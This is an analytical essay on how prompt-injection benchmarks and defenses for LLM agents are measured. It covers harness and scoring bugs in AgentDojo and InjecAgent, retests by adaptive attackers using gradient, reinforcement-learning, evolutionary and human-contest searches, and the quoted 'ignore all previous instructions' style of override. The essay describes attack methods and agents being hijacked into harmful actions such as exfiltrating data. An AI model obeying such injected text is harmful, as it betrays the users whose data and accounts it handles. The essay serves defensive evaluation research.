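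The paper also gives the starting figure as 70% in the text and 68.75% in another table, but the drop is very large in every case. It is less clear that 9.25% is the right figure, because the agent seems to choose its tools before it reads any tool output. In the corrected version, an injection may therefore arrive too late to make the agent add the attacker's tool. The original setup is closer to one where the user has already installed a malicious plug-in, and the corrected setup is closer to one where the agent must first select it. Both are reasonable to measure, but a paper would be wrong to report 74% as the general rate at which injections hijack agents.

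Harness errors can also make a defense look better than it is. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. The harness its developers use gives it an ASR of 0.5% on InjecAgent. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 5% with their own harness, against 16% for Llama 3.3 without that training. They were promoting a rival defense, but they investigated the gap carefully and published the counts.

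A reproduction of the other harness's prompt layout on the same model produced invalid outputs in 90% to 95% of the 100 test cases. Most of these outputs repeated the tool call that the user's task required and then stopped. The harness counted each invalid output as a failed attack. In one setting, there was one successful attack, four valid outputs that resisted, and 95 invalid outputs. The attack success rate was therefore 1% over all cases and 20% over valid ones. Five valid outputs are far too few to estimate a rate, so this setup can't show whether the model resists injections or just can't work in that format.

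Shilov and colleagues point out that the layout put the tool descriptions in the part of the prompt that the model had been trained to treat as untrusted. This can't fully explain the invalid outputs, because about 90% of outputs were still invalid when the same text was in the trusted part. The harness also adds a reminder of the user's task by default, which is itself a defense. On the untrained model, that reminder cut the success rate of basic injections from 46% to 10%, so a "no defense" attack success rate from this harness would be far too low unless the authors had turned the reminder off.

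### Scoring the result

Some of AgentDojo's utility checks are too rigid. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe a task, apparently the one with Bob's article, in which the check requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before. An agent fails if it sends a correct summary in two parts, or if it sends the summary and then obeys an injection by sending Alice a link. In the second case, the agent has a serious security problem, but it completed the user's task. The check counts the attack as both a success for the attacker and a failure for the user, so ASR and utility under attack no longer measure separate things.

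Agent Security Bench has cruder utility checks. Its tools return fixed responses whatever arguments they receive, and an agent gets full marks for calling the expected tools in any order. Llama 70B got perfect utility scores by calling every available tool at every step. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the benchmark also sets utility to zero whenever the agent calls an attacker's tool. Under that rule, no test could count as a success for both the attacker and the user, so the two rates could add up to at most 100%. But their table lists both rates as 68.75% for GPT-4o, a total of 137.5%. Either the rule did not apply in those runs or one of the columns is wrong.

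InjecAgent has no utility score, so a defense that blocks every tool output would get a perfect result. Some of its attacks are also hard to distinguish from legitimate content. In one case, the user asks the agent to read an email about a project, and the tool response contains a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain intersections. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the few attacks that still succeed against their Sanitizer to cases like this, where even a person would need more context to say what the agent should do.

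The largest scoring error Shaw's audit found came from checking only tool names. The harness recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, but the user's task often required the same tool. If a user asks for a database lookup and an injection asks for a different lookup that exposes bank details, the harness counts the agent as compromised even if it does only what the user asked.

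Shaw applied two rules to the same 258 saved runs. The rule based on tool names gave an ASR of 21.7%, and a rule that also checked the arguments, such as the recipient's address, gave 1.2%. The first rule therefore misclassified 53 runs. Shaw calls this an eighteen-fold inflation, but only three runs were real successes. All three were with GPT-5.6-terra, once with no defense and once with each of two defenses, and they seem to be the same attack. One more or one fewer successful scenario would therefore change the ratio a lot, but not the number of errors.

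The 21.7% is what the old rule would have reported on Shaw's runs, which used the new harness and delivered all payloads. It is not the result that the audited benchmark published. That benchmark's fourth defect was that it saved only overall percentages, with no record of tool calls, arguments or final answers. The missing records hid the other three defects, which Shaw could find only by comparing the source code with the test data. They also meant that the benchmark's significance tests used counts reconstructed from rounded percentages.

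### Why rescoring the same traces is strong evidence

When two teams get different success rates, the cause could be the model version, the prompts, random variation in the outputs, the environment or the scoring rule. Rescoring saved traces with a second rule keeps the tool calls and arguments the same, so any difference in the result must come from the rules. Even a small sample can show that the two rules disagree on these runs, though a larger one would help to estimate how often they disagree elsewhere.

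If one rule counts a run as a success and the other doesn't, readers can also settle the disagreement by opening the trace and checking whether the agent emailed bank details to a stranger or ran the query that the user wanted. This is much better than arguing about percentages, and it takes little effort because nobody has to run the model again.

Rescoring can still give the wrong result if the new rule is wrong. For example, the rule might expect one particular address and miss data that the agent sends somewhere else the attacker controls. Rescoring also can't fix problems that occurred before the scoring step. If the payload never reached the agent, the trace contains no evidence of what the agent would have done with it, and only a new run can provide that evidence.

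Shaw's most striking result is weaker evidence because it comes from such a rerun. The audited harness had reported an ASR of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell to 0 out of 43 with the corrected harness. A general breakdown of the model doesn't explain the drop, since it opened the content containing the injection in 41 of the 43 cases and completed the ordinary part of the task 72% of the time. But the rerun changed the payloads, the environments and the scoring rule at the same time. Some of the 62.8% may have been real obedience to the one crude payload that the old harness kept repeating, and the share can't be determined without the old traces. The old figure is unusable, but the rerun doesn't establish that the true value was zero.

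### What zero successes can show

Shaw cautions that the 0% does not mean Llama 3.1 8B is safe. One reason is that with no successes in 43 cases, the 95% confidence interval still extends to 8.2%. Even that bound assumes the cases are a random sample of the attacks that matter.

The larger problem is that the attacks were static, and an agent can resist a fixed set of texts because they share some superficial feature. InjecAgent's "enhanced" attack adds an emphatic demand to ignore all previous instructions and was supposed to be stronger than the basic attack. Against GPT-4o it is now weaker, succeeding 3.8% of the time compared with 8.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models to ignore text that looks obviously malicious. If so, a low success rate for this attack is little evidence of how well an agent would resist an injection that looks like an ordinary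 request.

A model can have an ASR of 0% on a benchmark's static attacks and still be almost completely vulnerable to other attacks. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an ASR of 0% on 100 InjecAgent cases with the benchmark's own attacks at medium reasoning effort. The ASR on the same 100 goals reached 97% with attacks written by a model that the researchers had trained for the purpose.

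If the test software works correctly, a high success rate for a fixed attack is more informative than a low one. When a well-known fixed attack succeeds in half of all cases, a skilled attacker can presumably do at least as well. A success rate of zero shows only that the agent resists the weakest attackers.

### How AgentDojo changed

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo as an extensible environment, and the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* show that they have repaired it repeatedly. One release corrected the check for a Workspace injection task that sometimes recorded a failure when the model had done exactly what the attacker asked. Another fixed several faulty task checks that a user had reported, and a later one fixed a calendar tool that computed the wrong end time. A repair to the travel suite introduced a new version of the benchmark,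 and a subsequent release fixed inconsistencies between versions. The notes run to version 0.1.34 of the software and don't mention the overwritten data that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in AgentDojo and fixed in a separate copy, AgentDojo-Revised.

The change from 629 to 949 cases came from *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's fork, or separately maintained copy, of the AgentDojo code. The fork fixed bugs, removed some low-quality tasks and gave the Workspace suite new injection tasks about stealing large amounts of data. According to its public record, dated February 2025, AgentDojo's maintainers had already merged these new tasks into the original.

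The record doesn't include the new total, but it can be calculated from the suite sizes. Workspace pairs each of its 40 user tasks with every injection task. It had 6 injection tasks in 2024, which made 240 cases, and now has 14, which make 560. The other three suites still have 389 cases between them, so the total has risen from 629 to 949.

The test set grew from 629 to 949 cases between June 2024 and February 2025, but results on the old set continued to appear. The leaderboard entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dated 24 February 2025, lists an attack success rate of 7.31%. That rate matches 46 successes out of 629, but no whole number of successes out of 949.

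The new cases can change a model's score substantially. The UK AI Security Institute maintains a port of the benchmark, based on version 1.2.1. Its documentation compares the port's results with the leaderboard's for the same GPT-4o version and the same attack. Benign utility is almost identical, at 69.07% on the leaderboard and 68.8% in the port, but the ASR drops from 47.69% to 31.4%. The leaderboard figure is 300 successes out of 629. If GPT-4o had failed all 320 new cases and nothing else had changed, the rate would be 300 out of 949, or 31.6%. This is so close to the port's result that the new cases probably explain most of the gap, although the port also uses its own software to run the agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ASR rose slightly, from 7.31% to 8.5%. The difference between the two models therefore shrank from 40 percentage points to 23, even though neither model had changed.

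### How recent papers ran it

Researchers also make choices that the name "AgentDojo" doesn't reveal. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used version 1.2.1 to test a new way of training Qwen3.6-27B to ignore injections. Shilov and colleagues ran the standard attacks, but for one experiment they selected 100 cases in which the fixed attack had failed against all three of their models and the attacker's goal needed only one tool call.

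| Test | Cases | Attack | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024 | 629, original release | "Important instructions" as the standard attack | Headline rate covers all cases equally |
| UK port, June 2025 | About 949, version 1.2.1 | "Important instructions" | Published results exclude the tasks that need a command line |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025 | 949, plus a revised version | "Important instructions" in the text, "tool knowledge" in the detailed tables | Headline rate covers the four suites equally |
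| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | 949, version 1.2.1 | "Important instructions" | User's prompt repeated for every model; context limit of 16,384 or 32,768 tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, 2026, one experiment | 100 selected pairs | Text optimized against each model | Only cases that the fixed attack had failed |

Comparing attack success rates from two papers can mislead if the papers average differently. Bhagwatkar and colleagues average the four suites, so the 105 Slack cases count as much as the 560 Workspace cases. Peng and colleagues average over cases, so Workspace makes up 59% of their total. Injections succeed much more often in Slack than in Workspace, so averaging over suites gives higher rates. GPT-4o's 34.2% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' detailed results would be 23.3% if every case counted equally. The 26.7% that Peng and colleagues report for Qwen3.6-27B before their training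 would be 40.3% if every suite counted equally. GPT-4o is harder to attack than Qwen when either method is applied to both models, but the two published figures suggest the opposite.

That comparison would be unsound anyway, because Peng and colleagues left a defense on for all their models, including the one they call undefended. The defense repeats the user's prompt, and in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' detailed results for GPT-4o it cut the ASR from 34.2% to 23.7%. Using it throughout is fair for comparing training methods, but 26.7% is therefore not the model's ASR without defenses.

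A smaller concern is that the compared models had different token limits. Peng and colleagues gave their own model and one baseline 32,768 tokens, and gave the original model and Meta-SecAlign half that. An agent that runs out of tokens can't finish the user's task or the attacker's, so a tighter limit can lower both utility and ASR. This probably made little difference in most cases, but the abstract compares an ASR of 4.7% for the new method with 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign, a difference of about seven cases out of 949, so even a few interrupted runs could matter. The paper also describes a successful attack in one place as calling the malicious tool and in another as completing the attacker's task. AgentDojo's own checks test the resulting environment, but given what Shaw found, authors should state which rule they used.

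### Standard or custom tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that future security evaluations drop InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench and instead use their revised AgentDojo with stronger attacks. InjecAgent is hard to justify as a test of defenses because it can't detect when a defense makes the agent useless.

Standard benchmarks also can't distinguish between defenses once attack success rates (ASRs) get close to zero. Several defenses in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' main table have an ASR below 1.5% on AgentDojo, and the differences between them can't show which would best withstand a serious attacker. In Shaw's custom suite, only one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-terra without a defense, so no defense could produce a statistically significant improvement. Shaw calculates that detecting even a fall from 60% to 35% would require 62 attack scenarios per condition.

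Custom tests can also cover risks that the standard ones leave out. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes why the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) extended AgentDojo. The original tasks did not include running a malicious program on the user's computer, stealing large numbers of files or sending personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to do all three. The average success rate across five selected injection tasks was 57%, but both the success rate and the potential harm varied widely between tasks. An average that counts a harmless email and the theft of many files equally is a poor guide to risk, even if every test case works correctly.

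Other people can't easily check custom tests or compare their results. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised the ASR against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% with new attacks, but have not published them. They have good security reasons for this, and the result is still strong evidence that the earlier rate was misleadingly low. But outsiders can't test whether a newer model resists the same attacks, or look for errors in how the harness delivered and scored them. Shaw also withheld the full attack suites until publication of the final version. A new harness has also had few users who might notice its bugs, whereas AgentDojo's flaws are well known largely because so many people have used it.

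The best compromise is usually to run a named, unmodified version of a standard benchmark and report the custom cases separately. If the standard run gives a result similar to earlier ones, readers have some reason to trust the harness on the new cases. Papers should also give the number of successes and cases for each suite, so readers can recalculate the average as they need.

Custom tests are most convincing when they vary one thing at a time. Scale AI's ASPI, which builds on AgentDojo version 1.2.2, tests whether agents are more vulnerable while asking the user for clarification than while carrying out a task. Its eight conditions separately vary the agent's state, the channel that delivers the attacker's text, and whether that text uses AgentDojo's standard wording. The rates aren't comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores, but this doesn't weaken the claim, which is about differences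 between conditions that share the same tasks and harness.

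## Defense claims retested by attackers who adapt

A low ASR on a benchmark can be weak evidence for a defense, even if the benchmark delivers every injection and scores every run correctly, because its attacks usually predate the defense. A real attacker can study the defense first, or keep changing the injected text until something works.

### What a defense claim covers

To call a defense robust is to make a claim about every attack within a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and can afford. Suppose that A is the set of all texts such an attacker could plant, and that sᵢ(a) is 1 if text a succeeds in case i and 0 if it fails. Leaving aside random variation between runs, the claim is about this quantity:

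worst-case ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ max sᵢ(a), with the maximum taken over all a in A

A static test tries only one or a few texts from A, so its ASR can't exceed the worst case and may be far below it. One successful attack method refutes a claim of robustness, but failed attacks support the claim only to the extent that they resemble the best ones an attacker could find.

An attack can be optimized without being adaptive. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers optimized injections against an undefended Gemini 2.0, then tried the same injections on the defended model. They call this test non-adaptive because they optimized the injections without the defense in place. Running a well-known attack algorithm without adjusting it to the defense has a similar weakness.

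Research on image classifiers had the same problem a decade ago. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many teams proposed defenses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at top conferences. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a single 2017 paper. New attacks also defeated classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered images. Classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks against them throughout training, and only against the type of attack used in training.

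### Twelve defenses, retested

Nasr and Carlini's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that researchers working on language models had forgotten this lesson. The team retested twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Some add wording to the prompt, while others train the model to resist attacks, filter text with a separate classifier, or rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The team posted the paper in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference, in 2026.

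They searched for attacks in four ways. Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to find promising changes of wording. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. In evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. The fourth method was a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which more than 500 people entered. The team tested each defense with the methods it thought most likely to work, so no defense faced all four.

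The ASR exceeded 90% for most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two defenses that rely on training, failed in every case tested. *MELON*, which is called a "provable defense" in its paper's title, had an ASR of 76% when the search used no information about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to have produced these figures.

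The appendix has more informative results for defenses against injections. The team ran the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario, and also tried AgentDojo's standard static attack.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
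| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

With no defense, the static attack had a 0% attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-5 Mini. Testing a new defense on this model with this attack would therefore also give 0%, even if the defense did nothing. With PromptGuard, for example, the ASR was 0% for the static attack and 75% for the search, the same as with no defense.

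The results in the table are also more mixed than the headline. The team tested these seven defenses on four models, and the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios for 14 of the 28 combinations. The lowest rate was 47%, for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, compared with 75% without it, a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios. Results varied a lot between runs, each scenario had only one run, and the authors expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. The figures still suggest that Spotlighting helped in this case, although the authors write that defenses based on prompting "offer no robustness improvement".

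### When the low number is correct

The original measurements may have been correct. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% (four successes) with static attacks on their 80 scenarios, and 96% with the search. With Spotlighting added to the same model, the rates were 1% and 99%.

Someone who doubted the 2% and repeated the static test would have got a similarly low number and might have felt reassured. But the mistake was inferring from one attack's low success rate that other attacks would rarely work either, and repeating the same test could not have exposed it. Some low static rates also depend on the model. MELON's was 0% on three of the four models but 23% on Llama 3.3.

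### "Perfect security" and a 30% success rate

In their abstract, Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" for their defense across four public benchmarks. Their Sanitizer's 16% attack success rate (ASR) on Agent Security Bench contradicts this. They also ran a staged test on AgentDojo's Slack suite, in which each stage attacked only the cases where earlier attacks had failed. This raised the Sanitizer's ASR to 30%. The test also included PromptArmor, a rival defense that uses a language model to detect and delete injections.

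| Defense | Existing attack | Disguised injections | Adaptive rewriting | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | +64.0 points | +3.5 points | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | +12.5 points | +17.5 points | 30.0% |

PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47%. Most of its failures in the retest came in the second stage, which used seven fixed templates, so a different static test would have been enough to expose the weakness. The adaptive stage added few PromptArmor failures, but only 28% of the cases were left by then. It broke one in eight of those, compared with one in five of the remaining Sanitizer cases.

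The 30% is best read as a minimum, since the adaptive attacker had only ten rounds per case. The ranking of the two defenses is less certain, because the same people designed the attacks and one of the defenses. The table covers only these two defenses, although they conclude that their strategy "bypasses all existing defenses".

The abstract criticizes the benchmarks' attacks as weak, and the authors deserve credit for attacking their own defense and publishing the result. But "perfect security" could at most describe the Sanitizer's performance against the benchmark attacks they criticize.

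### Learning from failure or just trying more often

Adaptive attackers usually get more attempts than static ones, and repetition alone raises the ASR. Two studies help to separate the effects.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on 100 InjecAgent cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense, and the attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense they tried on each agent. With no defense, the unoptimized attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna and 9% against Llama.

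For two of the defenses, they also compared attack texts that were optimized to get past the defense with attack texts that were optimized without taking it into account. One of these defenses flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other paraphrases whatever the agent reads.

| Defense | Agent | Optimized, defense ignored | Optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
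| Improbable-text filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Improbable-text filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns involve heavy optimization, so repetition can't easily explain the gap. Researchers who reported only the first column could truthfully say they had used a powerful optimizer. The study's main limits are that it used small models, allowed generous access and didn't measure how the defenses affect ordinary tasks. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone, and a combination might be harder to break.

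*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) tested newer models by having other language models attack them in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per attempt. The attacker saw each response before trying again, while the defending model started every round with no memory of earlier ones. After one round, the attack success rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and still rising.

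Those figures combine the effects of learning and repetition, so a control on three scenarios tested them separately. Attackers who had 15 attempts and could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who had 15 attempts but no record of the earlier ones won none of 36. In these scenarios, nearly all of the attackers' success came from learning.

The size of the gap between one round and fifteen is partly due to the benchmark's design, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. Their main test runs no tools and checks only what the model writes, so it measures the decisions an agent would make rather than completed actions. The abstract on their ICML page gives slightly higher rates of 8.3%, 11.1% and 19.0%. The difference is 13 more successes out of 945 contests, most likely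 because the scoring changed.

The saved attacks help explain why static tests become outdated. Of the successful sequences, 67% worked again when replayed against the model they had originally succeeded on, but only 12% worked against the other two models. A benchmark's attack collection usually consists of texts that worked on some earlier model, so a low ASR on a new model may mostly reflect poor transfer.

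### Were the attackers unrealistically strong?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Even so, the evolutionary search often needed few queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, its median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defense and between 14 and 46 with one. These medians leave out the scenarios it never broke, so they somewhat understate the number of queries needed.

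A better reason for caution is that the search had information an outsider would rarely see. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The human contestants did not get these scores or know which defenses were present, but for each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded. The search broke 69% of those scenarios, and the best contestant who tried all 29 broke 75%.

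That 100% is the success rate for many attackers taken together, while individual submissions against MELON succeeded between 0.0% and 2.4% of the time, depending on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports another public contest, in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts on 13 models. They broke every model, but only 3.2% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who can plant only one text, once, has a chance of success much closer to these per-attempt rates than to 100%, unless someone else has already found a text that works.

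Adaptive attacks also require less and less human skill. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes experiments in which coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defenses, including MELON, and wrote attacks tailored to them. These attacks raised ASRs by up to 50–60%. A threat model in which attackers can't do this is hard to justify in late 2026.

### What twelve out of twelve can and cannot show

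The twelve defenses were not a random sample, so the result can't be used to estimate the share of all defenses that would fail. Nasr and colleagues left out the type most likely to survive because their attack was bound to fail against it in most of the chosen scenarios. Systems of this type, such as CaMeL, decide which tools to call before the agent reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a new action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues add that these systems suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility.

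The twelve rates also can't be used to rank the defenses. The team acknowledges that it followed each original paper's evaluation, so the benchmarks and definitions of success differ. For example, the 100% for Circuit Breakers is a jailbreak rate on HarmBench, while the 71% for PIGuard is an injection rate on AgentDojo. Comparisons within the table above are sounder because the scenarios and the search were the same, although the team had to exclude some injection tasks for Protect AI.

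A defense that fails against a strong attacker may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed to attack Gemini from 13 to 46 and blocked the search entirely in 29% of scenarios. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few developers would accept.

Simpler measures can help too. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph in which they told the model to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. An adaptive attacker's success rate across six scenarios then fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, but did not change in one where the model had to protect a password.

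Results like these support a claim that a defense makes certain attacks harder, provided the authors measure how much harder, but not a claim that it solves the problem. A paper that replaces the stronger claim with the weaker one after a retest should also report how much extra effort the attacker needs, for example as the number of queries before the first success with and without the defense.

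### Newer tests and a reply

An adaptive attack can also be too weak. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a smaller version of Meta-SecAlign. Two static attacks succeeded in 4% and 7% of cases, averaged over 13 collections of text tasks. The trained attacker succeeded in 87% of single attempts, and almost always when allowed ten attempts.

The same team first tried a standard form of reinforcement learning, which reached an ASR of only 5%. Almost every early attempt failed, so the attacker had few successes to learn from and soon began producing repetitive texts. Had the team stopped there, it could have reported that Meta-SecAlign withstood an adaptive attack. The amount of training data also mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained on more varied examples, their ASR against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52% per attempt. Authors who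 report that a defense withstood an adaptive attack should therefore show that the same attack can break something else, preferably a defense that others have already broken.

Two of Meta-SecAlign's developers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, have since responded to the retests with a new defense, SecOPD, instead of disputing them. In the SecOPD paper, Peng and colleagues applied the Meta-SecAlign method to a newer model and trained a separate PISmith attacker against each defended version. With ten attempts per case, the attack success rate was 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% for SecOPD. Both rates are conservative because they counted an attack as successful only if two language models, asked three times each, agreed every time.

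The 9.0% rate is much better evidence than another low rate against static attacks, but the defense's own developers measured it, on tasks where the model only writes text. They tested agents that use tools only against static attacks. They write that future attacks may break the model and that they do not claim to have solved prompt injection.

Defenses that restrict an agent's actions have done better in outside tests, with exceptions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses with adaptive attacks. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five of them had kept the attack success rate near its minimum against static attacks. The adaptive attack raised that rate for all of these except Progent, which limits the agent's privileges. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) still considers it premature to trust defenses that restrict actions, because they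 had not faced a retest like the one that broke the twelve defenses.

In *INFUSE* (2026), versions of Progent and CaMeL adapted to agents that run shell commands gave almost no measurable protection. In nine of ten comparisons, the confidence interval overlapped with that of the undefended agent. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which left out much of CaMeL. In reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category got through on one model. "CaMeL" in a results table can therefore mean two very different levels of protection.

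A narrow claim is easier to establish than a broad one. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. The attacker broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. Ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence about leaks through responses, but checking responses would not stop an agent from making a harmful payment.

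Attackers are still hard to compare because few teams release attacks that others can run. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that defending models were less robust against stronger attacking models, but that missing code made it hard to compare its attack with earlier adaptive ones. On the same 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, a publicly available attack broke two and the new one broke six with 25 queries. That difference is too small to show which attack is better, and neither result shows how the models would have fared against the 2025 search.

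## What peer review and released code guarantee

Readers who can't check a preprint themselves often wait for the reviewed version or prefer papers that come with code. Peer review and released code help somewhat, but neither guarantees that anyone has tested the judge, the harness or the strength of the attacker.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 reviewed papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for common mistakes in peer-reviewed research that depends on large language models. They found 72 such papers from 2023 and 2024 at four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences. Of these, 38 study the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest use models for jobs such as finding or repairing vulnerable code.

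Two reviewers from a team of fifteen independently rated each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their differences. Only 25 of the 648 ratings needed a larger group to settle them. The reviewers' agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single rating.

| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly or likely present | Discussed by the authors |
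|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity: too little detail to identify the model | 53 | 9 | 0 |
| Data leakage: test material in the training data | 15 | 32 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy: claims about models nobody tested | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| Context truncation: inputs too long for the model | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity: one fixed or generic prompt | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Model collapse: training on model-written data | 10 | not stated | 0 |
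| Label inaccuracy: unchecked labels from a model | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Spurious correlations: reliance on irrelevant features | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Data poisoning: unverified training data from the internet | 3 | 17 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present, and authors discussed only 15.7% of all cases. Those cases include ones rated "likely present", where reviewers strongly suspected a pitfall but had no explicit evidence. Without them, authors discussed a little over a fifth.

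The claim about every paper also depends a lot on one strict rule. Reviewers marked model ambiguity as fully present if a paper left out even one relevant detail, such as the version of a hosted model, unless readers could work out the version. This pitfall alone affected 62 of the 72 papers. The 38 papers on model security and safety averaged just under two fully present pitfalls each.

### Which model did they test?

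Evertz and colleagues tested how much the missing details matter. They gave models a secret key with instructions not to reveal it, then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using sixteen kinds of attack. For hosted models, they compared snapshots, which are dated versions sold under one name. For open-weight models, they compared levels of quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits.

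| Model | Versions compared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Snapshots 1106 and 0125 | 4.6% and 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | Snapshots from May, August and November 2024 | 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit | Copies from two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke | 15.5% and 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2-bit, 8-bit and unquantized | 32.3%, 10.0% and 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B from Ollama | 2-bit and unquantized | 1.6% and 6.1% |

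A paper that reported "GPT-3.5 Turbo" without specifying the snapshot could have been off by a factor of more than three, and the later snapshot was more vulnerable. The GPT-4o snapshots differed by about nine successes in 1,000 attempts.

Evertz and colleagues write that heavily quantized models appear more vulnerable, but Llama 2 from Ollama seemed less vulnerable when heavily quantized, possibly because a badly degraded model can't follow the attacker's instructions either. The CodeLlama result is more troubling. Two copies with the same name and number of bits differed by more than 40 percentage points, so authors need to say exactly which file they ran.

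Another of their experiments is weaker evidence about snapshots because it compared one version each of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. They repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts, which the original paper said used GPT-4, and the share of hateful posts detected varied from 82% to 41%. This shows how much results can differ among models loosely called "GPT-4", but not how much they differ among snapshots of one model.

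An exact identifier helps, but a hosted model can change even when its identifier doesn't. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers from the same fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August. One bias in the model's answers roughly halved, another stayed the same to three decimal places, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. The vendor's documentation allows for changes to the software around the model, including its safety classifiers, and a new classifier could change an attack's success rate.

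Many models also become unavailable. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how models from several providers judged startup founders in September 2025, and returned to them a year later. By then, the providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the access route used in the test. The fourth still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. The study tested bias rather than security, but it suggests that the direction of a finding may hold even when its size changes.

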